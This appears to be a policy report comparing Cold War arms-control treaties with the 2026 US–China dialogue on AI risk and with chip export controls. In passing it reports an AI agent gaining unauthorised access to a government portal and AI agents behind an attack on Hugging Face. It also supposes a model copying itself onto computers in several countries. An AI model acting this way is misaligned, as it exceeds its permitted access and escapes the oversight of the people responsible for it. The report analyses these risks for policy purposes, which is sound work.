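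Rivals have reason to limit missile defences because these defences create a security dilemma. A country that could stop most incoming missiles might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to get through.

The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, both signed in 1972, did not provide for inspectors. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A similar American proposal had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough by 1972 that neither side had to admit the other's inspectors.

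Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile, so the negotiators limited silos but not warheads. The United States, which was ahead in fitting several independently aimed warheads to one missile, put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, adding 1,100 warheads without building any new silos. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s with bigger missiles that could each carry more warheads, and American planners came to fear that these could destroy their silos in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had managed the talks for President Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about where multiple warheads would lead. By 1990 each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

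The hedge was legal, and it probably made the agreement possible, since neither military had to give up the programme it cared about most. But the side that was ahead kept its advantage for only a few years, after which both sides were in more danger than before.

Satellites caught one important violation of the ABM Treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. In 1983 the Americans found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow said it was a station for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Verification succeeded slowly, and its success depended on a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations.

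The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended through withdrawal rather than cheating. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice because he wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. The United States left in June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. By then Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so Washington had less to fear from ending the arrangement, which fits Jervis's warning about a leader that loses little when cooperation fails quite well.

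Scholars still disagree about why the two governments signed the 1972 agreements. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for stability cannot by itself explain the talks, and that both powers were also trying to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration pursued them together in the ABM negotiations. If so, rivals can accept the same limit for different reasons, and one may be hoping to gain an advantage.

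### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It allowed work for peaceful and protective purposes and did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

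The United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969. These weapons added little to its large nuclear arsenal except the risk that poorer countries would copy them. That made it easy to sign a treaty without verification, since a Soviet violation would be bad but not ruinous. The country also kept a defensive research programme.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States accused Moscow of violating the convention but could not prove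 it.

Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes and described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that it had existed. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed the United States had given up its own biological weapons. Alibek had reason to excuse himself, but if he was right, the Soviet Union was cheating partly because it assumed the United States was too. Inspections might have corrected that belief as well as exposing the Soviet laboratories.

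This case counts against a simple version of Coe and Vaynman's argument, in which states sign only agreements they can monitor. It fits the stricter version, in which they define a "deal" as an arrangement under which no state arms, because monitoring was inadequate and a state did arm. Coe and Vaynman also point out that a total ban on nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons change the balance more when neither side is supposed to have any.

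The trade-off appeared again when governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but this time the more open country had more secrets to protect. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger confidential information at its biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

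### The INF Treaty: inspectors at the factory gate

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Such missiles could reach Moscow or the capitals of western Europe within minutes. They were carried on trucks that could move at night, so neither side could count them by satellite as it could count silos.

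The first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, failed partly over inspection. The United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, expecting the inspectors to study weapons that the treaty didn't cover. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and radar, and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

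The second round solved the problem by narrowing what inspectors could learn. At one Soviet factory, the banned SS-20 missile shared its first stage with the SS-25, which remained legal. Opening every container would have exposed the SS-25's design, so the Americans proposed a sensor at the factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing that design. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence from their own government, and that inspections might embarrass the army but would not change the balance of power.

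By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union had more missiles and gave up more, which is rare. Both sides kept sea- and air-launched missiles of similar range, which the treaty did not restrict, so neither gave up the capability entirely.

Routine inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. American officials later said that Russia had probably begun developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Washington raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. Russia replied that the missile's range was less than 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of its own violations, such as deploying launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The treaty no longer gave either side the right to inspections that might have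 settled the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a land-based cruise missile of the formerly banned range within three weeks.

The making of the INF Treaty is the best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, because the aims of the talks stayed roughly the same while the inspection plan changed. But Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 changed much else, and he might have accepted a cruder plan. The argument is less useful for explaining how the treaty ended. The United States believed it had detected cheating, but its main punishment was to withdraw, which would also free Russia to deploy the disputed missile openly. The United States waited years before withdrawing. It also had a new reason to leave, since China, which was never a party to the treaty, had built many missiles in the banned range.

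### Crisis channels

Some of the longest-lasting Cold War agreements did not limit weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both sides the first push toward serious arms control, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Official messages could take half a day to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their fleets were doing. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 addressed harassment between warships and aircraft, which sometimes led to collisions. It required captains to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Russia inherited both arrangements. They lasted because neither side could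 gain much by cheating and neither had to reveal a secret or give up a ship. They are the obvious model for the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in 2026, but their survival is weak evidence of their usefulness because an unused hotline would also survive.

### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse and helped both sides back away from the brink of nuclear war. By contrast, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that to protect the negotiating process, Washington typically avoids acting on an opponent's violations, and that it keeps observing agreements long after the opponent has stopped.

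The record partly supports the sceptics. The United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years before Moscow conceded, and it stayed in the INF Treaty for about as long after first raising concerns about the 9M729 missile. Patience worked only in the first case, and the main difference seems to have been who governed in Moscow.

The timing also weakens the case for the treaties. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986, fourteen years after SALT I. The deep cuts came when Gorbachev wanted to end the confrontation and the Soviet economy could no longer sustain it, so the later treaties may have reflected a political change more than they caused it. We cannot know whether the build-up would have been larger without SALT I. At a minimum, the treaties gave each side a better idea of what the other had, which reduced the danger of another scare like the one over missiles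 Khrushchev did not have.

### Nuclear limits since February 2026

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to deliver them, and it allowed on-site inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* calls this the end of more than half a century of mutual constraint.

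*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place for a time, but Washington did not accept, wanting instead a better agreement that included China. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* relays Moscow's account that it received no reply to its offer to keep the warhead limits for another year.

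On 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, both leaders and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the text set no ambitious goals. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the wording to a 1985 statement that preceded the INF Treaty by two years. But the five main nuclear powers also repeated the sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so saying it commits a government to very little.

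Disagreement over which countries to include has become an obstacle to a new agreement. The United States wants China to take part, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia says it can't ignore British and French weapons. The United States and Russia can each add warheads to their existing missiles, much as they did under SALT I, but SALT I limited the number of missiles and no agreement does now.

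### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Arms controllers could count silos, submarines and missiles, but a trained AI model is a file that an engineer can copy in minutes. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. AI is closer to the cyber weapon because it has both civilian and military uses. Data centres are large enough to count, but a rival would also have to know what ran inside them, and inspecting that again raises the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets.

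In the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments owned nearly all the relevant weapons and could order their own forces to comply. Private companies own the frontier AI models, so an American president who agreed on a limit with China would need a way to bind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and probably an act of Congress. Missiles also earned no revenue, so limiting them saved money, whereas a limit on AI would reduce both countries' revenue and perhaps slow medical research.

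SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and the INF talks took seven, including a break. If diplomats took that long to agree on a threshold for AI, it would describe systems several generations old by the time they signed.

Delegates in 1946 also knew what they were trying to prevent, because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that other technologies may not produce such visible harm before governments try to control them. The Hugging Face attack alarmed the AI industry, but it caused no destruction on that scale that could persuade a minister who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous.

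The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest of the four agreements to a limit on AI, and the least encouraging. It covered dual-use knowledge, the work could be done in ordinary-looking laboratories, and satellites were little help in detecting violations. An insider finally exposed the Soviet cheating. This suggests that any AI agreement should protect engineers who report a breach, in China as well as in the United States. Those protections will be much harder to negotiate than sensors at a facility's gate.

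## The US–China talks on AI risk

The United States and China have discussed the risks of AI at official sessions more than two years apart, and have promised to warn each other of serious incidents. By early December 2026, neither government had said publicly who would send such a warning or what would call for one. The two countries have not tried to negotiate limits on AI like the US–Soviet limits on missiles.

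### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. A senior director of the US National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing also saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. In Geneva the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

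In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because the United States had adopted the same policy for its own forces in 2022, and neither government gains from a machine that could start a nuclear war without its approval. Neither can check the other's command system, but the promise may still hold if neither is tempted to break it. Among other gaps, the promise would still allow an AI system to warn a president of incoming missiles and recommend a response, with only minutes left to decide.

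The Geneva channel lapsed after Trump took office in 2025, and the State Department envoy's post disappeared. Asia Society mainly blames how the channel was staffed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while AI advanced so quickly.

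Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks on AI risk, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said that month that the aim would be to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors and that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. In July the two sides had still not settled the place, agenda or delegations, according to Quartz (2026). China wanted technical talks rather than political ones and needed about a month to decide which ministries to send.

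The US and China held the first session in September, four months after the summit and just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it during a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in 每经网's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) adds that follow-up work will also go through the trade mechanism.

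This gives AI risk the attention of two senior officials who meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. It also ties the subject to tariffs, which are under a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. Beijing has previously suspended safety talks over unrelated disputes. In August 2022 it cancelled several military and climate channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore the main military channels only in November 2023.

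### Two versions of the September agreement

The two governments published separate accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed to in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
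| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also wrote that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it valued and respected the American term, according to 世界新聞網's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*, and kept using "AI".

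Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the negotiators probably mean the same technology. The wording could still cause trouble when an official has to decide whether to send a warning. Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that no company claims to have built. An American official who used that definition would have nothing to report, while a Chinese official who read "AI incidents" broadly could expect a call about a faked video or a self-driving car. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing on a list of examples, but have not published one.

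The difference over the date is smaller. A meeting in October would have fit only the American wording, but one in the second half of November would have fit the Chinese wording and, on an ordinary reading, the American one too.

### The exchange promised for November

In early October an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account of China's state broadcaster, gave an idea of what Beijing wanted from the next exchange. The article, which 华尔街见闻 reprinted as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November. It suggested three topics: a common scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider discussion that would include other countries. Washington had not published an agenda.

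Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship, as 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported.

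Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, with trade, Iran and farm sales also on the agenda. The Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The separate exchange between officials may have followed, but there is little public evidence of it. About two days after the summit, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it. On 24 November, an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of such a meeting or a list of attendees by early December. Officials may have met quietly, treated the Shenzhen talks as the promised exchange, or missed the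 date. The September session between Bessent and He is the only one whose leaders both sides have named.

### Who would call whom, and about what

Before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House did not define an incident in its published account. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments agreed to create a channel, but two months later the public statements still didn't show who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes.

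The missing rules would have to cover cases like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. If the portal had been Chinese, security staff there would have seen an attack coming from the United States, even though the intruder would have been a private company's software acting without instructions. There might have been no injuries, and OpenAI might not yet have known about the intrusion.

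Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that in a climate of deep mistrust, one side could easily mistake an incident of this kind for deliberate escalation. A call from Washington could prevent that, but only if Washington knew what had happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to announce that its agents were responsible. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents to the state, which is far too slow for an alert. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Beijing may therefore learn of a break-in long before Washington learns that an American model did it, so the two governments will need to use the channel to ask questions as well as give warnings.

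A government that had deliberately used an AI system to break into its rival's power grid could also call afterwards and falsely claim it was an accident. The receiving side would want evidence, such as records of the system's instructions, but those records would reveal how the lab trains and runs its agents. The same trade-off between transparency and security made inspections so hard in the Cold War. A warning without evidence is probably enough for a minor incident, but in a serious one the receiver will have to decide quickly whether to believe it.

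The Yuyuan Tantian article recognised several of these gaps. It asked which incidents the two sides should report, how soon, with what information, and what should follow if one side failed to report. The last question is the hardest because, as with members of the Frontier Model Forum, a lack of reports does not show that there were no incidents. Hiding an incident does limited damage if the victim can find the intruder without help. It would do much more damage if a model had copied itself onto computers in several countries, where an early warning might decide whether anyone could stop it.

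### The spoken agreement on military AI

Bessent counted the presidents' understanding on military AI among the main achievements of the trip to Asia. He told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi may have meant military systems among others, but China did not publish the commitment that Bessent described.

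That makes it weaker than the Lima statement, although it covers far more. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained which operations count as major, how much a human has to do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves forty targets an hour from a machine's list would count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Militaries therefore have a real temptation to break this promise, but hardly any to break the one about nuclear launch decisions.

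### What each government wants from the talks

Washington wants warnings and a shared understanding of the dangers, but not rules that could slow American companies. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said that the labs' technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers already use. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports that on 29 September, four days after the White House published its account of the agreement, Trump said he did not want to govern AI together with Xi because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. He repeated in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist regulation". Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in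 Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulations. He may have meant that each country should write its own.

Beijing asks for more. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In July, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in September he told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against misuse of AI. Joint rules would give China a say over a technology in which American companies lead. They would also make it harder for Washington to call Chinese AI a threat while cutting off China's supply of chips.

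But Beijing does not want to slow down. When Amodei called for pacing AI development in September, Chinese officials and state-backed media accused him of fearmongering to preserve America's advantage, according to ChinaTechNews. Trump had meanwhile called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Each government described the same proposal as a trick to benefit the other. A pause that both sides joined and could verify would give neither an advantage over the other, so their suspicion is partly about whether the other would really stop. Amodei gave Beijing another reason for suspicion because he wants tighter controls on chips for China alongside any slowdown at home.

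The suspicion extends to the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared falling behind, and that they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. Washington did tighten them, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Fudan University scholars say that competition has not eased but that both sides still find communication useful.

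### Subjects that rivals can discuss safely

If a government shared its safety research, some of it would also help a rival build more capable AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly out of work on making AI do what people want. It also turned language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and about twenty co-authors consider whether joint work in each area of research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival the opportunity to do harm. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Verification means checking what another party does with its AI, and shared protocols are common procedures for such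 things as testing a model or responding to an accident.

Their questions sort the topics on the American and Chinese agenda quite well. On testing models before release, officials could discuss how many times to repeat a test, how to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, and who should be allowed to see the results. Agreeing on such a protocol would give neither side a better model. The actual questions in a test for biological weapons would be riskier to share, because a good set of questions also lists the hard steps in making such a weapon. Sharing the test results would show a rival where a model's defences fail. Techniques for drawing out everything a model can do are also awkward to share, because they make the model more useful to its owner. Bessent spoke of "best practices", which suggests that he has procedures in mind.

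The United States and China can state the principle of human control over military decisions without exchanging any technology. For now, the promise is easy to make mainly because nobody checks it. Verification would be difficult because an inspector who could confirm that a human must approve every launch would also learn a good deal about how to interrupt one. Research might eventually offer a way to verify the promise without revealing that information.

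A warning about an incident that is detailed enough to be useful can also help an attacker. If an American model finds a new way into hospital software, Chinese hospitals need to know which software to switch off. The same information would help Chinese intelligence break into American hospitals that haven't yet fixed the flaw. The sender could reduce this risk by describing the target and the remedy but withholding the model's name and the method. The labs do something similar when they share signs of an attacker through the Frontier Model Forum without revealing anything about their own models.

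In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes another subject for the talks, the duties developers must meet before they release a system. Each government would impose these duties on its own companies, so the two countries would not need to exchange any technology, and the idea passes all three of Bucknall and co-authors' tests. The obstacle is political. China already requires companies to submit public chatbots to the authorities before launch, but the Trump administration has resisted comparable duties at home and is unlikely to accept them first in a negotiation with Beijing.

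### What unofficial meetings have contributed

Scientists and former officials from the two countries kept meeting while their governments did not, in what diplomats call "track two" contacts. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington began a joint project on AI and national security in 2019, and have worked on shared definitions of basic terms in both languages. In October 2026 Brookings hosted a discussion of practical ways to run the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

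The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together some of the field's best-known researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for international agreements on emergency preparedness so that national authorities could coordinate their responses to AI incidents. The governments announced their incident channel two years later. They may not have taken the idea from Venice, since the Cold War hotline is an obvious model, but officials could use the Venice proposals to fill in some of the details.

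The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met privately with Chinese AI experts in Geneva in 2023.

Participants in such meetings can admit doubts and try out ideas without committing their governments, so the results bind nobody. The red line on self-improvement is an example. Labs in the United States now say openly that their models do a growing share of the work of building the next ones. Because people still supervise that work, the labs could argue that they have not crossed the line, and no institution exists to judge whether they have. The Chinese participants are not fully independent, but this has an advantage. Some of them advise the government, so what they say in private may reach officials who would never attend.

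### Do the talks help, or stand in for action?

The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts cited by CBS News thought the new working groups mattered because they could keep disputes from escalating. The best support for this comes from Cold War navies, whose officers met every year to discuss each other's complaints. People who have already dealt with a false alarm together will probably handle a real emergency better. A phone number is much less useful if the person who answers has never spoken to the caller and doesn't know whether to wake a minister. The benefit therefore depends on the same people meeting repeatedly, but the Geneva talks stopped after one session.

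Sceptics can point out that since May 2024 the two governments have produced just one sentence about nuclear weapons, one spoken understanding that only the Americans have described in detail, and a channel without known rules. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted after the May summit saw an "uncertain promise" in the new arrangements. A summit announcement lets both presidents look responsible while giving up almost nothing, so neither learns much about the other from it.

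It's less clear that the talks have replaced anything. They would have done so only if one of the governments had held back a stronger measure because talks were under way. The Trump administration opposed joint rules before the dialogue and still does, and Beijing rejected a slowdown before anyone had set a date for the talks. The more likely harm is that officials come to rely on an untested channel. In a crisis, they might wait for a call that the other side has no procedure for making.

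The two governments could test whether it works. Each could name an office that answers at any hour, and the two offices could rehearse a case like the Australian one, with a private company's agent loose on a foreign government's computers. Neither would have to reveal anything about its models or give up any of its lead. Trump and Xi will probably meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a good occasion to announce the exercise.

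## Chip exports as leverage over China

The safety talks have covered subjects on which neither government gives up much. Chips are different because Chinese AI companies need far more advanced chips than China can make, and the United States controls most of the foreign supply. Washington could therefore offer chips in return for limits on AI. So far it has instead used this power to slow Chinese companies down, raise money and calm a trade dispute.

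### What each side can withhold

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. It also restricts the machines that make such chips, and in November 2026 it began to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The limits on machines may matter most in the long run, because they force Chinese factories to use older tools and an inefficient process. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, equal to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produced.

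China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of guided missiles and drones. It also exports gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors, infrared optics and ammunition. According to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, the United States will spend hundreds of billions of dollars and many years duplicating even part of these supply chains.

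A chip shortage slows Chinese labs over years, but a factory that runs out of magnets may have to stop within weeks. This gives China stronger leverage in short disputes, most of which have ended in its favor.

### Bans, sales and a truce

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to make it legal to sell in China. That summer the administration agreed to grant the licences, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* likens the policy to an auction of access.

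The two countries were also fighting a trade war. Trump imposed tariffs of more than 100%, and China restricted exports of rare earths. According to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, those restrictions made Trump retreat on tariffs. They also helped stop a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under US sanctions. The two presidents agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and have since extended it to 10 January 2027. The United States suspended the rule, and China suspended its newest mineral controls.

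The U.S. administration also held back from new controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026).

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States was getting little in return. A rule in January put a 25% tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States for testing. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*. The maximum of about 750,000 chips would be more than three times as many as SpaceX has in Colossus 1. But none had shipped, and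 Beijing told its companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese chips.

An offer of chips gives less leverage if the buyer turns it down. Beijing's refusal seems to reflect a wish to build up its own chipmakers more than a lack of demand. Chinese labs kept renting Nvidia chips abroad, and US prosecutors kept charging people with smuggling them into China.

### Restrictions on models and rented computing power

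American leverage also extends to AI models. In June 2026 foreigners lost access to Anthropic's strongest models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that by July, US authorities were using export controls to decide which American models companies could release to everyone and which they had to keep for approved users. It says this was partly because of a suspicion that someone in China could use the models to attack American infrastructure. A company can cut off access to a model within hours, far faster than a chip shortage takes effect, but a rule against foreigners also affects allies.

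MacCarthy describes similar moves in China, where the authorities want the most capable Chinese models closed and restricted to approved users. They have also told Chinese users to remove Anthropic's models, citing a risk of American surveillance. MacCarthy thinks both governments have reason to stop, since many American companies depend on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download.

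The United States has been slower to act on distillation. The US government has accused about half a dozen Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale", which China denies. The State Department told its embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models, but by mid-September the administration had not sanctioned the companies it accused. The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit* points out that a compromise would require the two countries to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence. Both countries have an interest in curbing the resellers on Chinese shopping sites who route questions to Claude through foreign servers. Bloomberg reports that Chinese regulators worry about the data that leaks out this way.

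For years, Chinese labs used data centres in countries such as Malaysia to rent the Nvidia chips that they could not import. The November 2026 rule closed this gap by requiring exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, roughly 1/300 of the number in the Colossus 1 data centre.

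The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has a narrower exception.

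Bessent had pushed for such a step for months, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a looser policy and other advisers didn't want to upset Xi. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent won only hours before Trump left for Asia. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a scandal over his relationship with an executive suspected of spying for China. She worked for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US authorities accused of helping to divert chips. Commerce put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November, four days after the Shenzhen summit.

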